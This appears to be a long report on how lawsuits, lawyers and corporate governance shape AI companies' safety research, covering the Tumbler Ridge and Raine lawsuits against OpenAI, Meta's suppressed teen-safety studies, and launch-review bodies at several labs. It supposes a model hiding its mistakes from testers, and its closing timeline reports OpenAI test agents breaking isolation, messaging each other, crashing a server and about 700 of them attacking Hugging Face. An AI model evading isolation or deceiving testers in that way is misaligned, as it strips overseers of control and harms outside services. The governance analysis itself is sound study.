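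Both men had reasons to think badly of Altman. Sutskever compiled his memos in autumn 2023, shortly before he voted with other directors to dismiss Altman, and he said days later that he regretted taking part. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) notes that both men later started their own AI companies. Amodei's company, Anthropic, is now OpenAI's closest competitor, but he wrote his notes while he still worked at OpenAI, so he could not have been promoting Anthropic at the time. The bigger risk is that both men had lost confidence in Altman and wrote down mainly the incidents that confirmed their view.

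Tech Brew quotes Altman as replying that his "vibes" did not fit much of traditional AI safety, and that OpenAI would continue to run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". He disagreed with his critics about what deserves funding as well as about what had happened. An executive who thinks researchers exaggerate a danger will spend less on it even without pressure from competitors or courts.

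### What is agreed about Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account without telling the police.

In a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote that an automated system had detected the user's account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether to ban it and whether to refer it to the police. OpenAI banned the account but "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for a referral. After the attack, the company discovered that the same person had opened a second account.

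The dispute is over what happened between OpenAI's review of violent ChatGPT logs and its decision not to alert Canadian police. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that about a dozen employees had discussed whether to alert the police and that managers decided against it (The Decoder, *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*). Families of seven victims sued on 29 April, alleging in one complaint that a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026).

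Thirty people who were present at the shooting filed complaints on 2 September, alleging that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, overruled the investigators. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes a teacher's complaint, in which the lawyers attribute the decision, "on information and belief", to the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him.

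Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. He said that the investigators report to him, not to Lehane, and that political and public relations factors play no part.

| Point | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's systems flagged the account in June 2025 and staff reviewed it | Agrees |
| OpenAI banned the account and did not tell the police | Agrees, and Altman has apologised |
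| The attacker opened a second account | Agrees, but says it did not know until after the attack |
| Investigators found a credible threat and recommended a referral | Says the company found no credible and imminent planning |
| Lehane or his staff overruled the investigators | Denies |
| Concern for OpenAI's image influenced the decision | Denies |

Kwon's statement addresses the last two points more fully than the one before them. Managers could have overruled a recommendation for reasons unrelated to public relations, such as privacy or a strict reading of the threshold. Executives would still have discounted a warning, but not for the reason the plaintiffs allege.

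British Columbia filed its own suit in September. The province also alleges that OpenAI's leaders rejected the review team's advice, and it argues that one phone call could have prevented the attack. None of its allegations has been tested in court (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

### Whether the decision was unreasonable

A company that reads violent conversations has to choose how readily it will call the police. Suppose its staff review 1,000 disturbing accounts in a year, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Under a loose rule, staff might refer 200 accounts, including four of the five attackers', but police would then visit 196 people who were no danger. Under a strict rule, they might refer 20 accounts, including two attackers'. Someone could sincerely prefer the strict rule and still be horrified that it missed three attackers.

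OpenAI faces commercial pressure both to report threats to the police and to protect users' privacy. When it disclosed in 2025 that it might refer threats against others to the police, Al-Sibai reported that many people were angry. Users who expect privacy may leave a service that reports them, and victims' families may sue one that doesn't. OpenAI has since changed its rule, and O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the same account today. This suggests the company now considers the old threshold too high, but not that anyone thought so in June 2025.

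The chat logs may help show how clear the warning was. OpenAI fought to keep them secret, but on 3 December US District Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that it had not given specific, compelling reasons for doing so. She ordered the release of most of the logs on 8 December, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Her finding does not address whether OpenAI was negligent.

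The logs contain what the user and the chatbot wrote to each other, but messages between OpenAI's reviewers and their managers would be better evidence of who overruled whom. The plaintiffs would need discovery to get those messages. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of the claims, arguing that they belong in British Columbia, where many witnesses and records are. That argument does not address what the managers knew. The province's attorney general answered that OpenAI made its decision in the United States.

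The case is mainly about a product safeguard. Even if the plaintiffs prove everything, their evidence might show how OpenAI handled one urgent warning without showing how it funds research into dangers nobody has reported yet.

### Raine and the suits over suicides

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, and that OpenAI had compressed months of planned safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denied responsibility. It told the court that Adam had bypassed its safeguards in violation of its terms, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

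The parents' lawyers' allegation about testing describes almost exactly what Choi and his colleagues' model predicts when the first company to launch gains a larger market share. The allegation is still unproven, but if OpenAI's schedules and messages from spring 2024 confirm it, they would be unusually direct evidence that a rival's plans shortened safety work.

It is also unclear whether a longer test would have found the problem. OpenAI acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) that some risks become clear only over a long conversation, or across several, when each message may look harmless. Another month of checking single answers might have missed such risks. Research on how a model's behaviour changes over weeks of contact with a distressed teenager would have had a better chance of finding them, but OpenAI would have needed to start it well before the final tests.

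Bond counts more than 30 other suits filed against AI companies by September 2026 over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Most concern ChatGPT, and they often rely on similar arguments, so their number is better evidence of OpenAI's legal exposure than of how its executives make decisions.

### Suits by governments

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It accuses the company and Altman of marketing ChatGPT as safe, including for children, and failing to warn of its dangers. Florida's attorney general is also running a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Bond. British Columbia's suit over Tumbler Ridge similarly alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe although its protections were "inadequate and unenforced", Weichel reports. OpenAI responded that it would keep working with governments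 and the police and continue its safety work.

The plaintiffs in these suits partly measure the company against what it told the public. Florida's attorney general can argue that OpenAI's product was less safe than advertised without working out how much safety research would have been best for society. That makes such cases easier to bring, but it also means companies can avoid them either by making the product safer or by promising less.

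### What OpenAI changed, and when

If lawsuits deter carelessness, OpenAI should have become more careful as its legal risk grew. It did add safeguards, and the order of events gives some idea of why.

| Date | What had just happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The Raines blamed ChatGPT for their son's death | Announced new safety measures and disclosed that it might refer threats against others to the police |
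| Autumn 2025 | The Raine case was under way | Introduced parental controls, with alerts if a teenager seems in acute distress |
| Before 26 February 2026 | Exact date unknown | Loosened its criteria for police referrals and brought in mental health experts |
| 26 February 2026 | Canadian ministers had summoned OpenAI after the shooting | Promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return |
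| April 2026 | Families were preparing to sue over Tumbler Ridge | Tested and then announced a feature that alerts a contact chosen by an adult user |

OpenAI's response to the Raine case best fits the idea that lawsuits deter companies from neglecting safety. heise online's *OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with* describes the new measures as a reaction to the tragedy that the parents blamed on ChatGPT, and parental controls followed within months. But the lawsuit also brought terrible publicity, so OpenAI might have added the same controls to reassure parents even if it had expected to win in court.

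Pressure from governments seems to have mattered more than lawsuits in February. The Logic reports that Canada's justice minister said the government would make changes itself if they did not come very quickly. OpenAI made its promises two days after meeting the ministers and two months before the seven families sued in California. It would not tell Global News exactly when it had loosened its referral criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether that change followed a lawsuit, the shooting or neither.

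Everything in the table is a product safeguard. OpenAI also says it has trained ChatGPT to recognise warning signs in long conversations, which probably required some research. Like the device makers that Galasso and Luo studied, OpenAI was working on a problem it had already been sued over.

No public evidence shows that the lawsuits raised or lowered OpenAI's spending on research into dangers other than mental health and violence, the subjects of the suits. Detecting a change would require its safety research budget before and after August 2025, divided by subject. Money might have moved towards mental health and violence while work on deception or loss of control stayed level or shrank. Comparing OpenAI with a company that faced fewer suits would help separate the effect of litigation from that of public concern about AI.

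Tumbler Ridge also offers evidence on whether lawsuits discourage companies from looking for harm. The plaintiffs' case is strong largely because OpenAI read the conversations and knew about the user. A company that never reviewed violent chats would have had no warning to ignore. Yet OpenAI has promised to monitor more, which is evidence against such an effect, at least where ministers and the public are watching. It is weaker evidence about private studies, because nobody outside a company would notice if it decided not to begin one.

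The closures that Campbell described came months before the Raines sued, so neither their lawsuit nor later ones can have caused the closures. Campbell said the company was turning towards products, which is a likelier explanation, though the closures would also fit a disagreement about which research was worth doing.

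## Lawyers and research findings at Meta

Lawsuits and former employees have revealed an unusual amount about how Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, decided to block or halt studies and what part its lawyers played. These disclosures are the most direct documentary evidence on whether fear of lawsuits suppresses safety research, but most of them concern social media and virtual reality, not AI models.

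### What the lawyers told researchers

The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023 under its consumer protection law. During discovery, Meta handed over four documents in which its researchers discussed advice from company lawyers, then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. Judge Yvonne Williams of the D.C. Superior Court ruled for the District in that dispute in October 2025, and her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion* describes what the documents contain.

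In two of the four, researchers relayed advice to remove findings that showed Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use them. The third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health because of litigation risk. The fourth was about a planned presentation to executives on teenagers' exposure to harmful content. All four date from November 2022 to July 2023, when Meta already faced a large group of lawsuits over the same subject.

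Williams assumed that attorney-client privilege covered the messages, but she applied the crime-fraud exception, which she read to include other serious misconduct. The exception requires only probable cause, which is much less than proof. She thought Meta had probably sought advice on obscuring its liability in the related lawsuits, but wrote that whether it had committed misconduct was not before her.

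Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*. Williams refused to reconsider in January 2026, but within days two California courts rejected the exception for the same documents, in rulings quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). In one, a federal judge relied on sworn statements from the employees, which Williams had declined to consider, and found that the versions from before and after the lawyers' advice still existed. In the other, a state judge in Los Angeles held that a company may take confidential advice on the direction of its future research and whether to publish it, as long as it doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation.

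The Chamber, a business federation, argues that lawyers have good reasons to review drafts. An employee may write "this is negligence" in a note without knowing the legal meaning of the word, or present a guess as the company's conclusion. If courts could expose all legal advice on drafts, companies might stop asking for it. The argument is reasonable when lawyers edit wording, but weaker when they block or redesign a study.

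Meta asked the District's highest court to overturn the ruling, but the court refused in July 2026, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026). But Meta could have won only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that it had used legal advice to further a fraud. A month earlier, a federal magistrate judge had again declined to apply the crime-fraud exception while ordering Meta to produce more versions of a disputed slide deck, according to the Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

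The courts disagree about whether the advice can stay secret, but much less about whether lawyers gave it. Williams noted that Meta had not disputed the accuracy of the messages. Four documents chosen by an opponent cannot show how often lawyers gave such advice, and the Los Angeles ruling suggests why outsiders may never find out. An earlier version of a finished slide usually survives a lawyer's edits, but a study that a lawyer talks a researcher out of leaves no such record, and the advice remains privileged.

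### What reached the head of Instagram

People involved testified at a federal trial in Oakland in August 2026, in a case brought by 29 states. MLex (2026) reports that the jury saw a 2023 chat in which employees complained that lawyers were redacting teen-safety information meant for Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram. According to the Daily Journal, other messages about edits to a presentation in July 2023 mentioned "litigation risk" and avoiding "more facebook files". The Facebook Files were internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former product manager, leaked in 2021.

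Francesco Fogu, Instagram's director of product design, acknowledged that a figure was removed from one slide in a 2023 presentation. The figure showed that teenagers saw 1.5 times as much bullying, hate, violence and similar content as adults. When Meta's own lawyer questioned him, Fogu said the figure appeared on a different slide, so the executives may have seen it anyway. Mosseri denied encouraging anyone to hide things from him. He also said that after the 2021 leak Instagram had moved sensitive research on teenagers into a single team and let fewer people see it, The Jerusalem Post reports. Lawsuits were therefore only part of the reason for Meta's secrecy, because the company had also learned that a leaked study could damage its reputation.

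George Volichenko, a data scientist who worked on Instagram's well-being team, testified that he was told the team existed primarily to protect Meta in upcoming lawsuits. His team wanted Instagram to turn on break reminders by default for younger teenagers. The proposal was not approved because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable", meaning that teenagers would have used Instagram less (Ortutay, 2026, *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature*). Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, answered that most teenagers didn't want the feature. Instagram made it the default in 2024.

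If Volichenko is right, the threat of lawsuits gave Meta a reason to pay for the team, but commercial goals limited what the team could change. An outsider who counted safety staff would not have seen those limits.

### Child safety in virtual reality

In September 2025, six current and former employees accused Meta of suppressing research on children who used its virtual-reality headsets. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified at the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2025) hearing.

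The six said that Meta had used lawyers to screen, edit and sometimes veto sensitive research since Congress began scrutinising the company in 2021. They alleged that the aim was to "establish plausible deniability", according to PhilSTAR Life's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies* (2025). In a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office in *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta*, several senators describe a "Social Issues Protocol" that required extra review of research on subjects such as suicide, bullying and trafficking.

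Sattizahn (2025), in *Written Statement of Jason Sattizahn*, accused Meta of manipulating research to cover up dangers to its users. He told senators that when his team learned of children in Germany facing sexual demands in virtual reality, Meta ordered the researchers to erase the evidence. Savage (2025), in *Statement of Cayce Savage*, wrote that her four years at Meta had convinced her that the company was uninterested in its users' safety. She led research there on young people's safety in virtual reality.

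Meta called the accusations nonsense based on selectively leaked documents. It said that it had never banned research with young people, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual-reality division on subjects including youth safety and well-being. That is a good answer to the charge that Meta stopped such research altogether, but it doesn't settle whether lawyers weakened the studies. The number of approvals is also hard to interpret without knowing how many studies researchers proposed.

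Some legal review was also unavoidable. US privacy law restricts what companies may collect about children under 13, so a researcher who records a ten-year-old without a parent's consent may be breaking the law. But for a service aimed at the general public, many of these duties apply only once the company knows that a user is under 13, which gives it a direct incentive not to find out. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, told the Oakland jury that the company took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to children under 13 (Ortutay, *Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach to kids, former engineer testifies*, 2026).

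### The halted Facebook study

In November 2025, lawyers for school districts filed a brief in the federal litigation *In re: Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2025). Reuters reported the brief's account of Project Mercury, a 2020 study in which Meta and the survey company Nielsen asked people to stop using Facebook. After a week, participants reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves less with others.

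The plaintiffs say that Meta then called off further work and did not publish the result. Internally, the company attributed the result to the "existing media narrative", meaning that participants expected to feel better without Facebook because they had heard so much about its harms. At least one researcher insisted that the study did show a causal effect. Another employee compared silence about the findings to tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed.

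Meta's scientific objection is serious, because people who give up Facebook know they have done so and researchers cannot give them a placebo. But this weakness in the first study was a reason to design a better one. A company that wanted the answer could have measured participants' expectations beforehand, or tracked changes in sleep and other behaviour as well as asking about mood.

Lawsuits are a less likely explanation than publicity because the project preceded the main group of cases against Meta by about two years, though the company could have foreseen some legal risk. Meta's silence also hid less than the comparison with tobacco implies. Hunt Allcott and other economists had already published *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), an experiment in which people who left Facebook for four weeks reported slightly better well-being.

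### Meta's rules for chatbots

The evidence about AI at Meta is of a different kind. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal standards for its AI chatbots, which allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the document. Meta confirmed that it was genuine, but said the examples allowing such conversations were erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about them.

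Filings in New Mexico's case against Meta, made public in January 2026, include internal messages from early 2024 in which child-safety staff objected to chatbots designed for romantic role play. According to employees' accounts, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wanted fewer restrictions than staff had proposed and rejected controls that would have let parents switch the chatbots off. Stone replied that New Mexico had picked documents selectively, and that even these showed Zuckerberg saying explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users.

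Safety staff had already described the danger, so nobody needed new research to see it. Meta's lawyers did not suppress a finding in this case, but they also failed to stop a rule that caused a scandal as soon as outsiders read it. According to the messages, Zuckerberg's position came from a dislike of censorship, not fear of lawsuits. The messages are better evidence that an executive discounted safety staff than that lawyers suppressed their work.

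### What the cases cost Meta

Meta lost several cases in 2026 before it settled with the states in August. The percentages below show each amount as a share of Meta's 2025 profit of $60.46 billion.

| Outcome | Amount | Share of 2025 profit |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico jury, March | $375 million | 0.6% |
| Los Angeles jury, March (Meta's 70% share) | $4.2 million | 0.007% |
| New Mexico judge, August | $567 million | 0.9% |
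| Settlement with the states, guaranteed part | $12.7 billion over ten years | 2.1% a year |
| Settlement with the states, conditional part | About $5 billion | 8% |

The New Mexico jury found that Meta had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that the judge's award is for treatment and prevention programmes. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent towards a young woman who had become addicted to their products as a child.

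The settlement is the largest payout by a technology company in a single case, according to *Meta's $17 billion child-safety settlement is the biggest tech payout ever* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Meta denied wrongdoing. It pays the guaranteed part in annual instalments, which lowers its present value to about $7.8 billion at a discount rate of 10%, or 13% of one year's profit.

Meta's profit is large enough that it can afford the payments. Whether they deter it depends on how much the disputed features earned, which is not publicly known. If those features had added 5% to profit, or about $3 billion a year, they would have earned $30 billion over ten years, and the settlement would have been a tolerable price. According to an internal document shown to the Oakland jury, Meta sometimes chooses not to comply with regulators and to "accept a fine".

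The deterrent is stronger than the table shows, for two reasons. Nearly 2,500 plaintiffs have similar cases in the California proceeding that produced the Los Angeles verdict, and if each won the same $4.2 million from Meta, the total would be $10.5 billion. The settlement also restricts teenagers' use of Facebook and Instagram for at least five years, with a default limit of two hours a day across both apps, which only a parent can lift, and a block between midnight and 6 a.m.

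Competition shaped these terms. If TikTok and YouTube accept the same framework, Meta's daily limit for teenagers falls to one hour, the night block lengthens to nine hours, and both last for ten years. Meta argued that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The conditional payment also depends on Meta's rivals, and OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026) includes Snap in that group. The Daily Journal reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers doubted the condition would be met because the other companies were not parties to the case, but she approved the deal the same day.

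The settlement also creates an independent research foundation, and Meta will give it data from users who consent. Lawsuits gave Meta's lawyers a reason to restrict the company's own research, but may now lead to more research by outside researchers. That benefit would not show up in a count of Meta's internal studies.

### How much carries over to AI companies

Meta's lawyers worried about research on people its products might already have harmed. The nearest equivalent at an AI company is research on users who become dependent on a chatbot or talk to it about suicide. A study of whether an unreleased model deceives its testers is much less useful to a plaintiff, because nobody has been injured. The threat of lawsuits will therefore probably discourage research on users more than research on deception in unreleased models. Most of the suits against OpenAI concern the kinds of harm that research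 on users would study.

So far, OpenAI's conduct on that subject is mixed evidence at most. In October 2025, two months after the Raine family sued, it published an estimate that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. A company mainly concerned with keeping damaging numbers from plaintiffs would be unlikely to publish this one. But OpenAI released it with evidence that its newest model responded better, which could help its defence.

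The best-documented case of lawyers altering AI research comes from Google. In February 2021, Reuters reported on an email from Google researcher Nicholas Carlini about a paper on extracting private training data from language models. He wrote that company lawyers had made the team replace "dangers" with "risks" and "concerns" with "considerations", and delete a finding that a model had leaked copyrighted text. Google denied trying to control the tone and said it had corrected inaccurate legal terms. The lawyers softened the paper's warning but did not stop its publication.

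A few months earlier, Google had told the researcher Timnit Gebru and her colleagues to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models or remove their Google affiliations from it. Google said the paper ignored relevant research, but many of its staff called the decision censorship. Reuters also found that Google had introduced a "sensitive topics" review, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before starting work on certain subjects.

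The main known dispute at OpenAI is about economic research. Tom Cunningham left the company's economic research team in September 2025. WIRED reported that in a parting message he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. Others told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should build solutions as well as publish research on hard subjects, and OpenAI said it had expanded its economic research. The complaint is about publicity rather than liability, and most safety teams don't study job losses.

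No public document shows a lawyer at OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI stopping a study of a dangerous model because of how a court might use the findings. This may seldom happen, or plaintiffs may not yet have obtained the messages that would reveal it. The District of Columbia needed almost two years of litigation, and a mistake by Meta in handing over the documents, to learn what Meta's lawyers had advised.

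## How a safety warning travels inside an AI company

A researcher might find that a model due for launch in three weeks sometimes hides its mistakes from testers. The finding can delay the launch only if it passes from the researcher to a manager, a review body and an executive, and sometimes to the board. Anyone on this route can stop the warning or tone it down, often without being dishonest.

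### From the researcher to the reviewers

The researcher has to decide whether to report the result. It may be a fluke, and a false alarm would damage the researcher's credibility with the colleagues whose launch it delayed. Staying silent carries no penalty unless the problem surfaces later and someone traces it back to that silence. If the researcher sees a 5% chance that speaking up would mean losing the job and $3 million in unvested shares, the expected loss in shares is $150,000. Most of the benefit of speaking up would go to people outside the company, so the researcher faces a smaller version of the company's own externality.

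A manager then has to summarise the finding for a launch review, where "We saw this in 4 of 200 trials and don't know why" may become "low rate, will monitor". Managers get credit for launching on time and seldom for preventing an accident. But a safety team that never reports a problem is hard to justify, and a manager who passed the warning on in writing is in a better position if something goes wrong.

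Small losses at each step add up. If a warning has to go through four people, and each passes on 80% of the serious warnings they receive, only 41% reach the executive, who may then sincerely believe that the company has few problems. A second, independent route that worked equally well would raise the figure to 65%, which is a good reason to let staff report anonymously to someone outside their chain of managers.

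### Who advises and who decides

At OpenAI, the warning should reach the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient. It is supposed to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

The group cannot block a launch or delay the decision. The chief executive, or someone he designates, appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decision, and can do so without the group. The chief executive is also responsible for funding the framework's safeguards, while the group can only recommend longer-term investments. A warning that calls for new research therefore goes to the person who is also responsible for the launch date.

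One argument for this arrangement is that a committee that could veto launches without bearing the consequences of delay might block too many. Another is that everyone knows whom to blame if a single executive ignores good advice. The framework also lets employees request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. The researcher can therefore find out whether the warning was passed on, and report a suspected breach of the framework if it was not.

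Anthropic gives much of this work to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. In an earlier version of its scaling policy, Anthropic committed to keeping the post and to letting staff anonymously notify the officer of possible violations. Under that version, the chief executive and the officer decided on launches together and informed the board.

According to AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports go through an outside tool to the officer, Jared Kaplan. Complaints about the officer go to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. The tool can hide who made a report, but the people who judge reports are co-founders who help run the company. The channel seems open to outside research partners as well as staff, but it covers only suspected breaches of the scaling policy, and the researcher's finding might not breach any rule.

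The other companies publish less about their decisions. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025), internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council approve the plan for dealing with a dangerous capability, which is a stronger power than giving advice. Meta's Frontier AI Framework (also February 2025) leaves the decision to a leadership team that can demand more tests or protections. xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) relies on "risk owners", individuals responsible for particular dangers.

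| Company | Who assesses the danger | Who decides on release | Who can overrule that |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board and its safety committee |
| Anthropic (earlier policy) | Staff who write capability and safeguard reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board |
| Google DeepMind | Safety staff, then internal councils | Councils approve the response plan | Not stated |
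| Meta | Research and product teams, with other reviewers | Leadership team | Not stated |
| xAI | Risk owners | Not stated | Not stated |

### OpenAI's board safety committee

On paper, the strongest check at any of these companies is the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. In 2024 OpenAI made it an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI restructured a year later, two state attorneys general made the committee's powers a condition of not objecting.

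The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) provides for an "effective approval right" over OpenAI's actions on safety and security. The company's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own thresholds. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), directors deciding such matters must consider only OpenAI's mission of making artificial general intelligence benefit humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. Competition could still affect their decisions, since a director could argue that the mission would suffer if a less careful rival took the lead.

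Kolter testified in Musk v. Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. He was describing his own committee, and the public does not know which models or dangers were involved, but his sworn testimony is some of the best evidence that a warning can delay a launch. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports another case, in which OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar".

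Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that criticised the restructuring, doubts that the committee can do its job. The committee's members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. Every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sits on the board of the company they are meant to oversee. OpenAI had a year to appoint a second director who would serve only the nonprofit, but after ten months it had not done so. It had appointed two directors to both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

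The committee also depends on company leaders to brief it before major releases, so it may never hear about a warning that a manager softened weeks earlier.

### What staff and owners can do to a board

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. It had full legal authority to do so, and no investor could vote the directors out. But he returned within five days, after more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which offered to hire them. Many stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, although loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain its decision probably mattered too.

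OpenAI reported in March 2024 that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the board to dismiss Altman. But directors who tried to enforce a safety warning against a popular chief executive would face the same risk of a staff revolt. A month after Altman's return, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which let the board overrule him, as TechFinitive's *OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework means board can veto CEO Sam Altman* pointed out. The board could already overrule or dismiss him in November 2023, but it had no way to do so without losing the staff.

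At Anthropic, by contrast, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects most of the board. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. The founders lose this control if the number of them in the company that holds the share stays below three for 90 days.

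The trust does not review launches. It could choose directors who would block one, but that would be slow if the launch were three weeks away. Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. A similar coalition brought Altman back, but this one's power is written into the company's rules. He sees the trust as a sensible governance body but not one designed for AI safety.

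Outside investors have little say at Anthropic. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from its November share sale and a private sale alongside it, and that several of its suppliers bought shares. None of these buyers can outvote the founders, whether they want more safety research or less. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that the founders' control could protect long-term research from demands for faster returns, but also concentrates authority in a small group.

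If Anthropic under-invests in safety research, pressure from shareholders' votes is an unlikely reason. Pressure from customers, rivals and computing contracts is still a possible reason, because the founders have to respond to it however many votes they hold.

### Why employees keep quiet

The management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken argued in *Organizational Silence* (2000) that employees withhold bad news when they share a belief that speaking up is futile or dangerous. They traced this belief partly to managers who fear criticism, or who assume that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Centralised decisions and a lack of formal ways to report upwards strengthen the belief.

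That paper was a theory, but Milliken, Morrison and Patricia Hewlin tested part of it three years later by interviewing 40 employees in several industries. Of these, 85% recalled an occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. They could give more than one reason:

| Reason for silence | Employees who gave it |
|---|---|
| Fear of being seen as a troublemaker or otherwise viewed badly | 12 of 40 |
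| Fear of damaging a relationship | 11 |
| Belief that it would make no difference | 10 |
| Fear of retaliation or punishment | 9 |
| Concern about harming someone else | 8 |

The sample was small, and the issues included ordinary complaints about colleagues and pay. AI companies also differ from most workplaces in ways that should make people more willing to speak. They employ people to find dangers, and a well-known researcher who leaves one company can usually find work at another. Many researchers have argued with their employers in public. Large shareholdings should make employees less willing to speak, as should a belief that their company is at least safer than its rivals. Employees who believe this may worry that a damaging disclosure would help a worse company win.

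Reporting channels and laws against retaliation mainly address the fear of punishment, which fewer than a quarter of interviewees mentioned. A researcher who thinks the launch will go ahead anyway has little reason to use even a perfectly safe channel. To change that belief, a company would have to show staff cases in which a warning changed a decision. OpenAI could do this by telling staff why the two delays Kolter described happened.

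### How warning signs become normal

A warning can also fail after everyone has heard it. The loss of the space shuttle Challenger killed seven people in January 1986. Hot gas had escaped past the rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan showed that engineers had first seen damage to such seals in 1981. Each time they found damage, they and their managers analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again. Each safe return made the next instance look less alarming, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

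On the evening before the Challenger launch, engineers at the company that made the shuttle's boosters recommended waiting for a temperature of at least 53°F (12°C). NASA managers challenged their data, which were incomplete, and the company's managers withdrew the recommendation. The presidential commission on the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch did not know about the original recommendation.

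Vaughan found that managers had largely followed NASA's rules, and that pressure to fly had shaped what they regarded as normal long before that evening. She rejected the common view that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule. If AI companies work the same way, critics who look for an executive choosing profit over safety may not find one, even where competition is doing harm. The harm could come from short deadlines and from requiring staff to prove that a model is dangerous, when the company should require proof that it is safe.

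OpenAI's written procedure places the burden of proof on the side of caution, because the advisory group is meant to recommend release only if it is confident in the safeguards. However, that review concerns planned launches, and the most serious known failure happened during internal testing. Not For Private Gain assembled this timeline of the weeks before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face:

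| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 12 May | Agents that OpenAI meant to isolate from each other exchanged messages; a team noticed that month but did not grasp the significance |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a test, but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server, which OpenAI then patched |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
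| Later in July | About 700 agents took part in the attack, and OpenAI needed a week to realise that its models were responsible |

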